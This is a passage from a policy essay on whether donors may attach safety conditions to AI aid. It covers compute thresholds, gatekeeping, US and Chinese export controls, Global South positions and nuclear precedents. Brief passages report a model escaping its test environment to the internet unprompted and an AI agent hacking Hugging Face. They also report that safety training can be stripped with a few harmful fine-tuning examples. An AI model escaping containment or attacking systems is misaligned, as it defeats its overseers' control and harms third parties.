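- Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds.
- Multiplying the two gives about 6×10^24 operations.

The assumed speed is realistic. Many data-centre chips can in theory reach 10^15 operations a second or more, but in a real training run they spend much of their time waiting for data. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in a little under two months. Outside estimates put the training total at around 3×10^24 operations, which implies a similar speed per chip.

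The team's model would reach about 62 per cent of the 10^25 operations above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Euronews (2025) reported that in November 2025 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the EU's proposed amendments did not raise this "outdated" threshold. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and the threshold still stands. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended law, lists eleven changes, none of them to the threshold, and the duties on general-purpose models continue to apply.

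The pool is only slightly below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, though. Chips 1.7 times as fast would take the team past it in the same 90 days, and the original chips would reach it in 145. The pool would reach the stricter limits that treaty drafters have proposed, 10^24 and 10^21 operations, in two weeks and 21 minutes respectively. Falling below the EU's threshold also doesn't make a model safe. DeepSeek used roughly a third of that amount for V3, which was one of the strongest open models of its day.

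The EU uses the threshold to decide which developers owe extra duties. A donor might borrow it as a limit on what the pool's users may do, but that limit would miss the likelier dangers, because a person who wants to cause harm has little reason to train a large model from scratch. They could instead fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on selected examples. This takes much less compute because someone else has already done the training that made the model capable. If a person downloaded an open model with 70 billion weights and fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens (word fragments) of material about breaking into computers, the training would take about 4×10^19 operations, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Eight of the pool's chips could do this in under four hours, and the EU's threshold is about 240,000 times higher.

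Removing a model's refusals can take even less. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, got past the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. A person who only runs an open model to plan attacks does no training, so the training count stays at zero. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token. Even at a tenth of its theoretical speed, the pool could run more than 10,000 copies of the 70-billion-weight model at once, each writing 50 tokens a second.

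The pool therefore adds some risk abroad, but mostly through uses that a limit on training runs wouldn't restrict. A donor who took this risk seriously would ask the operators to identify their users and watch for unusual jobs.

Access to a model with strong hacking ability can lead directly to harm in other countries. According to the World Bank, Anthropic's Mythos model was reportedly able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major web browser tested and in Linux, the operating system behind most modern computing. Because people around the world run much of the same software, a flaw found in Nairobi can also be used against a hospital in Lima. Weaker tools have already done damage. In December 2025 hackers used Claude, another Anthropic model, to steal 150 gigabytes of Mexican government data, and in 2026 Amazon researchers found that attackers with off-the-shelf AI tools had breached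 600 firewalls in dozens of countries.

The model itself can be a danger, as well as its users. During testing, Mythos found a way out of its test environment to the internet without anyone asking it to, so anyone who hosts such a model has to contain it as well as guard it. But defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, and the countries with the fewest security experts need it most. A donor adds much less risk by giving access only to a national security team than by giving it to every civil servant.

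### Whether the condition would lower it

A condition that limits the hacking model to named defenders would probably lower the risk if the donor hosts the model, because the donor can then close an account instead of relying on promises.

Open models weaken this argument considerably. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2, a free model, hundreds of millions of times, according to Dennis and colleagues. A refusal prevents only the harm that the donated model would allow beyond what free models already do, so it achieves very little if the person turned away can download a model that is nearly as good. With the hacking model that difference may be large at first, but it shrinks as free models catch up, so a donor should review the condition regularly and drop it once the advantage has gone. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models released openly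 has been falling since 2020. If that continues, refusals will become more effective, but poorer countries will have fewer alternatives when they dislike a donor's terms.

Open models have the opposite effect on conditions attached to compute. When anyone can download a capable model, a person still needs chips to modify it or run thousands of copies, so checking how people use the compute pool becomes more useful.

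The condition can also backfire if governments refuse it and turn to other suppliers. Suppose assistance without a condition creates 10 units of risk abroad, and the condition cuts that to 4. A government that refuses gets its compute from a supplier who checks nothing, which creates 12 units. The condition then lowers total risk only if fewer than three in four governments refuse. A weaker condition that only cuts the risk to 9 does more harm than good if more than a third refuse. These numbers are invented, but they show that a donor has to estimate how many governments will refuse before claiming that a condition makes anyone safer. A burdensome condition that reduces risk only slightly is the most likely to fail.

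### Whether a milder step would do as well

A condition can intrude by demanding things of the recipient or by leaving the donor in control. API access requires little of a partner country but leaves the donor in control, and a government might reasonably prefer to hold its own copy of the model under strict security duties. It isn't always obvious which arrangement is less intrusive, so the donor should ask the partner country.

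The best reason to doubt that milder steps are enough is that some mistakes are permanent. If a donor gives away the weights of a dangerous model and then pays for good defences, those defences have to hold everywhere, against everyone who has a copy. A condition set before the transfer avoids this.

But donors have hardly tried the mildest step, helping countries deal with attacks wherever they come from. The World Bank's *Digital First Responders* (2024) reports that high-income countries have more than 500 computer security incident response teams, which detect attacks and get systems running again. Only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to FIRST, the leading international network of such teams. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts teams and the other counts countries, and a country can have a team outside FIRST. But Biometric Update's *World Bank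 experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* reports the experts' estimate that only 20 per cent of low-income countries have a fully functional team.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in November 2026 that models may come from a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere and the capacity is not there", as reported in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A donor can pay for response teams without setting any terms, and this reduces the harm from all attacks, including the many that don't involve AI assistance. This is a realistic option, since the World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists national response teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic among the results of its work. Dennis and colleagues also suggest sharing AI tools built for defence.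 They point out that the United States shares satellite position data with other governments, including China's, because everyone loses if satellites collide.

The chatbot, then, needs no condition to protect other countries. The chip pool's operators can look for suspicious jobs without any change to national law, so a broader policy condition isn't justified. Response teams alone aren't enough for the hacking model, because they can't stop someone from stealing it. As a compromise, the partner country's team could use the model on the donor's servers. But as the team scanned its own government's networks, the donor's logs would fill up with a list of that government's weaknesses, which the donor's intelligence agencies would very much want to read. A local copy would avoid that, but it is the arrangement that most endangers everyone else. The donor could reduce the problem by letting an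 outside body host the model, or by keeping only enough of the logs to detect misuse.

### Whether the donor is the one to set it

Even if a condition is useful and nothing milder would work, someone could object that the donor has no right to impose it. The donor's best answer is that without the condition it would share responsibility for the harm. A shopkeeper who sells a rifle to an unlicensed customer is partly responsible for what the customer does with it, and a donor who provides a hacking model without safeguards is in a similar position. Like the claim that donors may choose what they pay for, this argument supports safeguards much better than policy conditions.

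The objection is that the danger comes mainly from the states and firms that set the terms. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that this happened days before the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models, and that the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff. No recipient of AI assistance was involved. A minister in Dakar could ask why 2,000 university chips need monitoring when companies with far more chips are so lightly supervised.

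Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues discuss the same problem in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something everyone can use without leaving less for others. If AI safety is one, every country benefits from it and has some reason to contribute, but each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Blomquist and colleagues warn that this shared duty must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have far more power to prevent harm. They also say safety requirements should not hold back poverty reduction.

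The objection doesn't cancel the duty to protect third parties. A family in Lima whose hospital loses its records is no better off because an American company was careless too. But the objection shows that donors who put all their effort into conditions on aid are working on the smaller part of the problem. It also means recipients can fairly demand that the donor's own companies accept terms at least as strict for the same AI capability.

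### Threats, offers and baselines

Donors tend to describe a condition as part of an offer that the partner country can decline, while governments that dislike the condition often call it a threat. The philosopher Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) gives the standard account of the difference. A proposal is a threat if it leaves the recipient worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it leaves the recipient better off. The difference matters because threats usually coerce people and offers usually don't.

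Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer then depends on the baseline, or what would "normally" have happened. In one of Nozick's examples, an addict's regular dealer refuses to sell him drugs for the usual $20 and will supply them only if he beats someone up. That is a threat, because the addict normally gets his supply for money. If a stranger made the same proposal, it would be an offer. Likewise, a donor's condition is a threat if the recipient would normally get the aid without it, and otherwise an offer.

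| Baseline | What the partner country would have without the proposal | What the condition amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The donor had never become involved | No donated compute | An offer |
| The donor goes on as before | The cloud time it already uses, on the old terms | A threat |
| The donor didn't restrict exports | Chips bought on the open market | A threat, if the restrictions are what keeps the chips out |
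| The donor does what it owes | Whatever it has promised or has a duty to give | A threat, if the promise came without the condition |

The second baseline becomes more important over time. A country that has put its hospitals' software on donated cloud time can't easily go back, and Dennis and colleagues warn that withdrawing benefits can leave a country more vulnerable than it was before. A donor who plans to set conditions should therefore set them at the start, because adding them in year three is more like what the dealer does.

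Nozick also considered cases in which the two baselines give different results. If a slave owner beats a slave every day and proposes to stop for a day in return for some task, the proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens and a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one. This rule helps partner governments only if they normally receive the aid without the condition or are owed it on those terms. No country is owed an unguarded copy of a model that can break into hospitals abroad, and none has normally had one, so a condition on that model is an offer under both baselines. By contrast, a donor who threatens to switch off the cloud time a country's hospitals already use unless its government signs a treaty is making a threat on nearly any account.

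A proposal can be a threat without being wrong. Police threaten people with arrest, and a threat that prevents grave harm to others may be justified. But a donor who makes a threat has to rely on the first three premises, because it can no longer defend the condition by saying that the recipient could have refused.

### When the recipient is also the likeliest victim

Dennis and colleagues warn that misuse of AI might do the most harm in poorer countries. A 2022 ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual GDP, according to *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025). If such countries would suffer most from a leaked model, a condition that prevents the leak is largely for the recipient's own good, and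 so is again open to the charge of paternalism.

Suppose a security rule costs a government $3 million a year and prevents an average of $4 million in damage, $3.5 million of it at home and $500,000 abroad. The rule is worth its cost, but mostly to the country that pays for it, and the danger to others justifies only about $500,000 of that cost. If the donor insists on the whole rule because it will save the country money, it is overriding the government's judgement about risks to its own country. The donor could instead pay $500,000 towards the rule and let the government decide whether to pay the rest. A government that values its own safety would agree, and one that refuses might have better uses for the money, such as vaccines. If the rule prevented $4 million in damage abroad, that alone would justify the cost.

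Some researchers from the Global South argue that catastrophic risk is their concern too, which makes it easier to imagine governments there adopting such rules themselves. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), the Kenyan scholar Cecil Abungu and co-authors Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan criticise the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter for preventing an AI catastrophe. They argue that countries such as India and Singapore, and coalitions of southern countries, could have real influence, citing the way companies build and use advanced models and the part southern countries have played in writing international rules. On this view, these countries should help write the safety terms rather than simply receive them along with AI chips.

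Wiaterek and colleagues, including Adan, make an economic case for safety. They reject the idea that poorer countries must trade safety for innovation, and cite M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, which people adopted partly because they trusted its security. They also cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, as an example of importing technology without attending to local risks. Both examples concern ordinary reliability, so they support local testing more directly than precautions against a global disaster.

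Governments have also become more interested. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues. Barbados co-hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN that November. Neither fact shows that these governments would accept a donor's conditions, and the summit set aside one discussion for countries that fear missing out on AI's benefits.

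Southern researchers also disagree about what safety includes. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies objects that wealthier nations have largely defined the term. Ramlal (2025), in *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies*, wants it to cover the loss of Creole languages from AI systems, foreign control of local data, and countries' ability to withstand job losses. The commentary doesn't dispute catastrophic risk. But much of the Caribbean economy depends on tourism and call centres, so a government there could fully accept the argument about models that can hack and still ask why a donor so concerned about safety has no plan for call-centre workers who lose their jobs.

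## Gatekeeping and how AI restrictions have been received

Governments can agree that AI is dangerous and still distrust those who offer to protect them from it. The United States and China are home to the leading AI companies, so they have the most to lose if others catch up. When either restricts access on safety grounds, other governments have to judge whether it is trying to prevent harm or hold back competitors.

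### Gatekeeping, paternalism and safeguards

Gatekeeping means restricting others' access to something to keep an advantage over them, whatever the stated reason. A paternalistic donor, by contrast, withholds something because it thinks the recipient will be better off without it. Of the five complaints about aid conditions, gatekeeping is closest to the complaint that donors serve their own interests.

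A recipient that complies with a safeguard can otherwise use what it receives as it likes. Compliance helps much less under gatekeeping, because the restriction keeps the recipient behind the controller however carefully it behaves. For example, requiring a data centre to check who its users are is a safeguard, while limiting how many chips certain countries may have, however well they guard them, looks more like gatekeeping.

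A single restriction can serve both safety and the donor's own interests. Offering a hacking model only through an API protects the weights, but it also earns fees for the donor's company and lets the donor cut the recipient off. The officials who approved the restriction may have had either purpose in mind, and may disagree about which mattered. Outsiders can't inspect their motives, so they have to look at what the restriction blocks besides the danger.

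### How sharing can turn into coercion

Dennis and colleagues at GovAI warn that powerful states could use the sharing of AI's benefits to coerce poorer countries. They describe two ways this might happen. One begins with ordinary trade:

1. Chips or models would have reached a country through normal sales.
2. A frontier state (one whose companies build the most capable models) puts new controls on those sales.
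3. The frontier state offers to ease the controls if the country signs an agreement. The agreement shares some benefits but mainly preserves the frontier state's lead.
4. The country signs, because the deal is better than the controls, although it is worse than the trade it would have had.

Suppose open trade in chips is worth $10 million a year to a country, trade under the controls $2 million, and the deal $6 million. The frontier state can report $4 million a year of assistance, though the country is still $4 million a year worse off than before the controls.

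A supplier can also gain leverage by giving a government cheap access to a foreign model, which the government then builds its tax office and clinics around. Once switching is difficult, the supplier can threaten to revoke access unless the government adopts certain policies. Nobody has to have planned this, since a later government in the supplier's country might notice that it had this leverage.

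Dennis and colleagues add that even well-meant safety measures can be somewhat coercive. Restrictions on misuse can concentrate power in a small group whether or not anyone intends it, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did by locking in the inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons. They also worry that if shared compute comes with a way for outsiders to monitor its use, recipients must accept outside control to gain access, which undermines the self-determination that sharing was meant to support. This objection seems too strong for simple usage reports, since a university that reports its largest training jobs still chooses its own research, but it is fair for a system that shows a foreign government everything the university does.

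The argument is hypothetical, and GovAI cites no case of an AI supplier doing this to a poor country. How likely it is depends on how many suppliers there are. Wiaterek and Snoeij see AI benefit-sharing as another form of soft-power rivalry, like foreign aid. They think it may affect the global order more than aid does, because middle powers supply a smaller share of AI resources than of aid. But a supplier that cuts off one client gives all its other clients a reason to leave, so it can't use the threat often.

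### Kicking away the ladder

The best-known version of this complaint comes from trade policy. In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the economist Ha-Joon Chang argued that Britain, the United States and other rich countries protected their young industries with tariffs and subsidies while catching up, then used trade agreements and loan conditions to press poorer countries to give up the same tools. The title comes from Friedrich List, a German economist who in 1841 accused Britain of climbing to the top and then kicking away the ladder.

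The charge is easy to extend to AI. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3×10^23 operations and did not need permission. Two of the four treaty thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues list, 10^21 and 10^23 operations, are lower than that. Under either one, a university in Ghana would need permission to train a model with that much computation in 2027.

Douglas Irwin, an economic historian, objected in a 2004 review that Chang looked at countries that grew rich behind tariffs but not at those that had tariffs and stayed poor, so the book doesn't show that tariffs made them rich. The same doubt applies to training large models, which may not be how a poor country gains most from AI. The UN's scientific panel has stressed that countries don't need frontier models to benefit.

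The other reply is that people sometimes ban a route to wealth because they have learned that it hurts others. Chang notes that rich countries also restricted child labour late in their development. That is a reason to be patient with poorer countries, but not to recommend child labour. If training very capable models is dangerous to everyone, a limit may still be justified even though the leaders have already passed it.

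Gatekeeping is much harder to justify if the leading countries exempt themselves. Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty would audit any model above its threshold, including American ones, so leading countries would also have to pause and seek approval. Export controls, by contrast, restrict what foreigners may buy but leave domestic companies free to keep building more advanced models.

### American restrictions and offers

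On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy them almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as China and Russia, could buy almost none. All other countries, including India, Brazil and most of Africa, were capped at about 50,000 advanced chips each for 2025 to 2027, not counting orders of up to about 1,700 chips. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. The official reason was to keep advanced AI away from adversaries, who might otherwise get chips through third countries.

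For most poor countries the cap would have mattered little. A regional pool of 2,000 chips, like the one in the last section's example, would have used 4 per cent of one country's allowance. India's companies would have felt the cap much sooner. Smaller countries would have been more exposed to higher prices. From the New World's *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion* objects that the rule's compliance costs would have made American AI more expensive in the Global South, while Chinese companies could expand there freely. *An Open Door*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that controls aimed at China could spill over onto developing countries that want to build their own systems, and push them towards China. Both arguments appeal to American interests, so they are evidence that the rule had drawbacks abroad, but not much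 evidence about whether it was fair.

The rule offered two ways to get more chips. A company could do so by meeting security standards, as one would expect of a safeguard. A government could double its national cap to about 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. This second route closely resembles the trade version of GovAI's argument, in which a state imposes a control and then eases it in return for concessions. Meeting security standards did not remove all the limits, since even a trusted American cloud company could put no more than 7 per cent of its advanced computing capacity in any one middle-tier country.

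The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The caps never took effect, so their effects can't be measured. Their withdrawal wasn't a clear gain for poorer countries. In the same week the administration announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have money and bargaining power. Officials in Accra could at least read the tier rule and work out what Ghanaian firms were allowed to buy, which they can't do when Washington negotiates with one country at a time.

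That July, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health and farming. The government helps the chosen groups with finance and diplomacy. The packages must comply with American export controls. The order's stated aim was to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

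The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) criticised Washington's international AI policy for stressing export controls above all and devoting few resources to the spread of AI in the Global South. The programme responded to that criticism. Partner countries may well welcome the offer, and none has to accept it. But if one national group supplies every layer, a government that later dislikes the group's terms will have to replace a great deal at once. The exports programme therefore fits GovAI's worry about dependence better than it fits the definition of gatekeeping, and nobody has claimed that the programme's main purpose is safety.

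The danger of dependence became clearer in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order from the same month disclaimed any licensing requirement. A ministry abroad that relied on either model lost it for 19 days over a matter between an American company and the American government.

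The legal grounds for American export controls are national security and foreign policy. A danger is plausible here, since an earlier Anthropic model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, but foreign governments were badly placed to judge whether it was real. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models.

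### China's draft controls

Chinese leaders present China as a country that shares its technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should "help Global South countries enhance their technological capabilities". China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about AI divides in July 2026, according to the title of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2025 report from a Chinese-led programme, argued that countries seeking strategic advantage through export controls had a "zero-sum game mindset", and warned that this weakens other countries' ability and willingness to take part in safety governance.

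Eleven months later, on 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

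Under the exemptions, a developing country can still download most of the Chinese models it already uses. But it could only rent access to a restricted model, so it would depend on a Chinese company's servers. Safety researchers propose much the same arrangement, which they call structured access. A government that had counted on China as the alternative to American terms might reasonably wonder how long that alternative will last, especially since open Chinese models are the main reason a country can still get AI after Washington refuses it.

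### What southern governments asked for

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Group of 77 had prepared its position in New York on 8 May. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay's delegation warned on the group's behalf that measures restricting the flow of technology risk "widening the AI divide" and that governments must examine them carefully. The delegation asked for capacity-building that is "demand-driven, country-led, and aligned with national development priorities", which applies the aid principles of the Paris Declaration and the Accra Agenda for Action to AI.

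The group did not name the United States, and its phrase "carefully examined" leaves room for some restrictions. The sentence also suited China, which negotiates alongside the group and was then the main target of American controls. By October, China was drafting its own controls.

The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered in Geneva in July, no longer includes the complaint about restrictions. It calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and measures the Dialogue's success by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, finance, technology and partnerships. The group accepted that safety, security, transparency and human oversight matter, but added that such principles "must be accompanied by concrete support". A donor could meet that demand by paying for the testing it requires. The group also wanted full respect for "policy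 space", a government's freedom to choose its own policies, so a condition that reaches into national law would meet resistance.

African leaders spoke more bluntly. Their remarks here come from the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript that sometimes garbles words. Mohamed Menfi, who heads Libya's Presidential Council, said he was conveying a "unified African position". He told delegates that Africa had fewer than 2 per cent of the world's data centres, and blamed unequal distribution on "bad will" in the sharing of resources and technology. Lesotho's deputy prime minister said small states needed the capacity to take part in developing and governing AI as well as access to it, and recommended open-source software and open models to reduce dependency. A year earlier, African participants in another dialogue had rejected "passive dependency" and stressed sovereignty,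 according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

The South Centre, a Geneva-based think tank that belongs to developing countries' governments, argued in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that discussions of AI governance are legitimate only if the Global South takes a substantive part and has "an equal voice". It wanted mandatory technology transfer and rules that work together without being uniform. It also supported open-source AI, partly as a way to avoid locking countries into one company's or country's technology. That objection to lock-in applies to both American and Chinese packages.

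India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in its series held in the Global South. Eighty-nine countries, including every G7 member, and the EU endorsed the summit's New Delhi declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). By March, 92 countries had signed, according to a South Centre policy brief. India's technology ministry said the declaration called for cooperation while "respecting national sovereignty".

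One of the declaration's seven themes is secure and trusted AI, but neither of the two voluntary commitments that companies made at the summit covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The companies agreed to gather evidence on how people use AI, including its effect on jobs, and to improve evaluations in under-represented languages, which also matter for safety. At earlier summits, such as those in Britain and South Korea, companies had made promises about safety.

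The co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue found much the same priorities. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw views converging in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divides that hold countries back, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Catastrophic risk is not among them. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three international lawyers who read the delegations' statements found that the recurring theme was access to AI and the capacity to set conditions on it. So governments expect someone to set conditions, and want to be able to do it themselves.

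These lawyers also noticed that the Group of 77's statement doesn't mention human rights, while Uruguay's own statement does. Uruguay delivered both statements. A group of more than 130 countries leaves out whatever its members can't agree on, so an omission is weak evidence that individual members don't care about the subject.

### Southern demands for stricter rules

Some southern governments and campaigners want stronger rules than the donors do. Russell Dlamini, the prime minister of Eswatini, told the Geneva plenary that voluntary principles "are not enough" and asked for rules "that can be audited", enforceable nationally and across borders. He also expressed concern about loss of control, saying that AI systems must not determine their own growth outside clear human authority. In the same speech he insisted that small states must not become mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere,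 and he evidently saw no conflict between this and his call for stronger rules.

The Group of 77 had said in May that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks. It was more concerned with discrimination, surveillance and manipulation than with weapons, but a government that wants binding rules on those harms does not oppose binding rules in general. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center on AI Governance, a research institute in South Africa, called safe, secure and trustworthy AI "crucial" for Africa and asked for a global fund for compute. Kenya's Philip Thigo urged southern countries to take a more active role and make sure that everyone is included, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026).

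The harshest criticism came from two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. In a joint statement of 3 July, which appears in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they declared that the course of AI innovation "has consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". The coalitions were objecting mainly to companies rather than to safety conditions. They complained that American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of AI data-centre capacity, while southern communities supply cheap labour, minerals, land and water and get little say. They also argued that trade, tax and patent rules work against developing countries, an argument close to Chang's.

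In the full text, which CIPESA (2026) published, the coalitions call for more restrictions on AI. They want developers to follow the precautionary principle and governments to impose a global moratorium on selling or using high-risk systems such as spyware, social scoring and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They also want each country's duties to depend on its responsibility and means, a principle from the climate talks, and they want publicly owned compute that researchers in developing countries could use.

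A donor could support a good part of this programme. But a condition that applied precaution to a university in Dakar and not to the companies that supply it would be the opposite of what the coalitions asked for. They would probably take it as further proof of their accusation.

### Telling the two apart

Southern governments therefore have reason to look closely at any restriction, and outsiders can check several things without knowing anyone's motives.

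| What to check | Suggests a safeguard | Suggests gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|
| When it ends | When the risk does, for example once free models are equally capable | It stays, or the controller moves the limit to keep its lead |
| Whom it binds | The controller's own companies too, for the same capability | Only foreigners |
| What earns relief | Proof of good security | Concessions on unrelated policy |
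| What else it blocks | Little beyond the dangerous use | Ordinary uses, or buying from a rival |
| Who can question it | Anyone, because the reasons are public and someone reviews them | Nobody outside the controlling government |

The American tier rule's limits on model weights worked like a safeguard, but its chip caps did not. The weight limits did not cover open models, or closed models less powerful than the best open one, so they would have eased as open models improved. The chip caps applied no matter how secure a country's data centres were, but not to the United States or its close allies, and a government could raise its cap by changing its clean energy policy.

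The withdrawal of Anthropic's models does worst on openness, because foreign users couldn't examine the reasons for it. In other respects it doesn't look like gatekeeping. An American company lost business and the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, which does not fit well with an aim of protecting an American lead. China's draft exempts what is already public, which counts in its favour, but it would let Chinese companies use at home what they may not deploy abroad. How much that matters will depend on the final list and on whom the ministry licenses.

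None of these checks is conclusive by itself. A controller can publish some of its reasons and withhold others. The terms of relief are probably the most useful check, because a government can read them on the day of the announcement. It takes years to find out whether a restriction ends with the risk, and the controller usually decides when the risk has ended.

A condition can also change from a safety measure into a way to keep a customer, even if its wording stays the same. A donor has a good reason to limit a hacking model to a partner country's security team while nothing comparable is available. If the donor still requires the team to pay to use its servers after free models have caught up, the condition only locks the team in as a customer.

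## Safety terms in nuclear, ozone, cyber and health assistance

Governments attached safety terms to technical help long before AI assistance existed. Four cases are documented well enough to compare: nuclear technology, ozone-depleting chemicals, cyber security and disease outbreaks. In all four, harm that begins in one country can spread to others, so donors could claim to be protecting third parties. Recipients readily accepted some of these terms and challenged others in court. The most likely explanations for the difference are who wrote the terms, whom they bind, who judges compliance and who pays.

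### Nuclear technology

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology while checking that nobody turned it into weapons. Article III.C of its Statute forbids the agency to attach "political, economic, military, or other conditions incompatible with" the Statute to its help. This rules out only incompatible conditions, and the Statute sets strict conditions of its own. Under Article XI, a government that wants help with a project must promise not to use it for any military purpose. It must also accept the safeguards in Article XII, which let the agency examine a plant's design, demand records of its nuclear material and send inspectors. The Statute therefore separates safeguards from policy conditions. The IAEA can insist on counting the fuel rods in a reactor it helped to supply, but it can't ask the government to change its trade policy.

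Twelve states, including India, prepared the draft, and 81 adopted the Statute unanimously in October 1956. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic programme, nevertheless objected that safeguards would bind only the countries that needed help, while those able to build their own reactors, including the ones making bombs, would escape them. The same objection applies to any condition attached to a gift, and a minister in Accra could raise it against safety conditions on AI assistance.

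India's first nuclear test shows the risk of loose terms. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Governments that take technical help from the IAEA now promise not to use it for research on any nuclear explosive device, including one described as peaceful.

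The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, greatly widened the inequality that Bhabha complained of. Article III requires each "non-nuclear-weapon State Party" to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, whether or not another country supplied it. The five recognised weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty, and let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose to offer. In exchange, the weapon states promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

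Many governments think the five have not kept the second promise. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. In 2008 the main supplier countries exempted India, which had never signed the treaty, from their rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. India kept its weapons and gained access to the nuclear trade that other countries had given up weapons to obtain.

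Nearly every state belongs to the treaty despite resentment of its terms, but that resentment has made countries less willing to accept further obligations. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out any new inspection duties until the weapon states made progress on disarming. As a result, the system lacks some of the checks that safety experts want. Signing shows that a government preferred joining to staying out, but it may still think the terms unfair decades later.

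Developing countries also complain about how the IAEA funds technical help. All members pay for inspections through the agency's regular budget, with rich countries paying most. Technical help is paid for mainly from a separate fund of voluntary contributions, so the agency cannot count on that money.

### Iran, Syria and the rule against politics

The ban on political conditions was hardest to uphold when the IAEA had to decide whether to help governments it was also investigating. In September 2005 its 35-member Board of Governors found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. The following year Iran asked for help with the safety of a heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type whose spent fuel is a good source of plutonium for bombs, and the Board set the request aside. In December 2006 the UN Security Council, in resolution 1737, limited the agency's help to Iran to food,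 farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The Board then fully or partly halted 22 of Iran's 55 projects.

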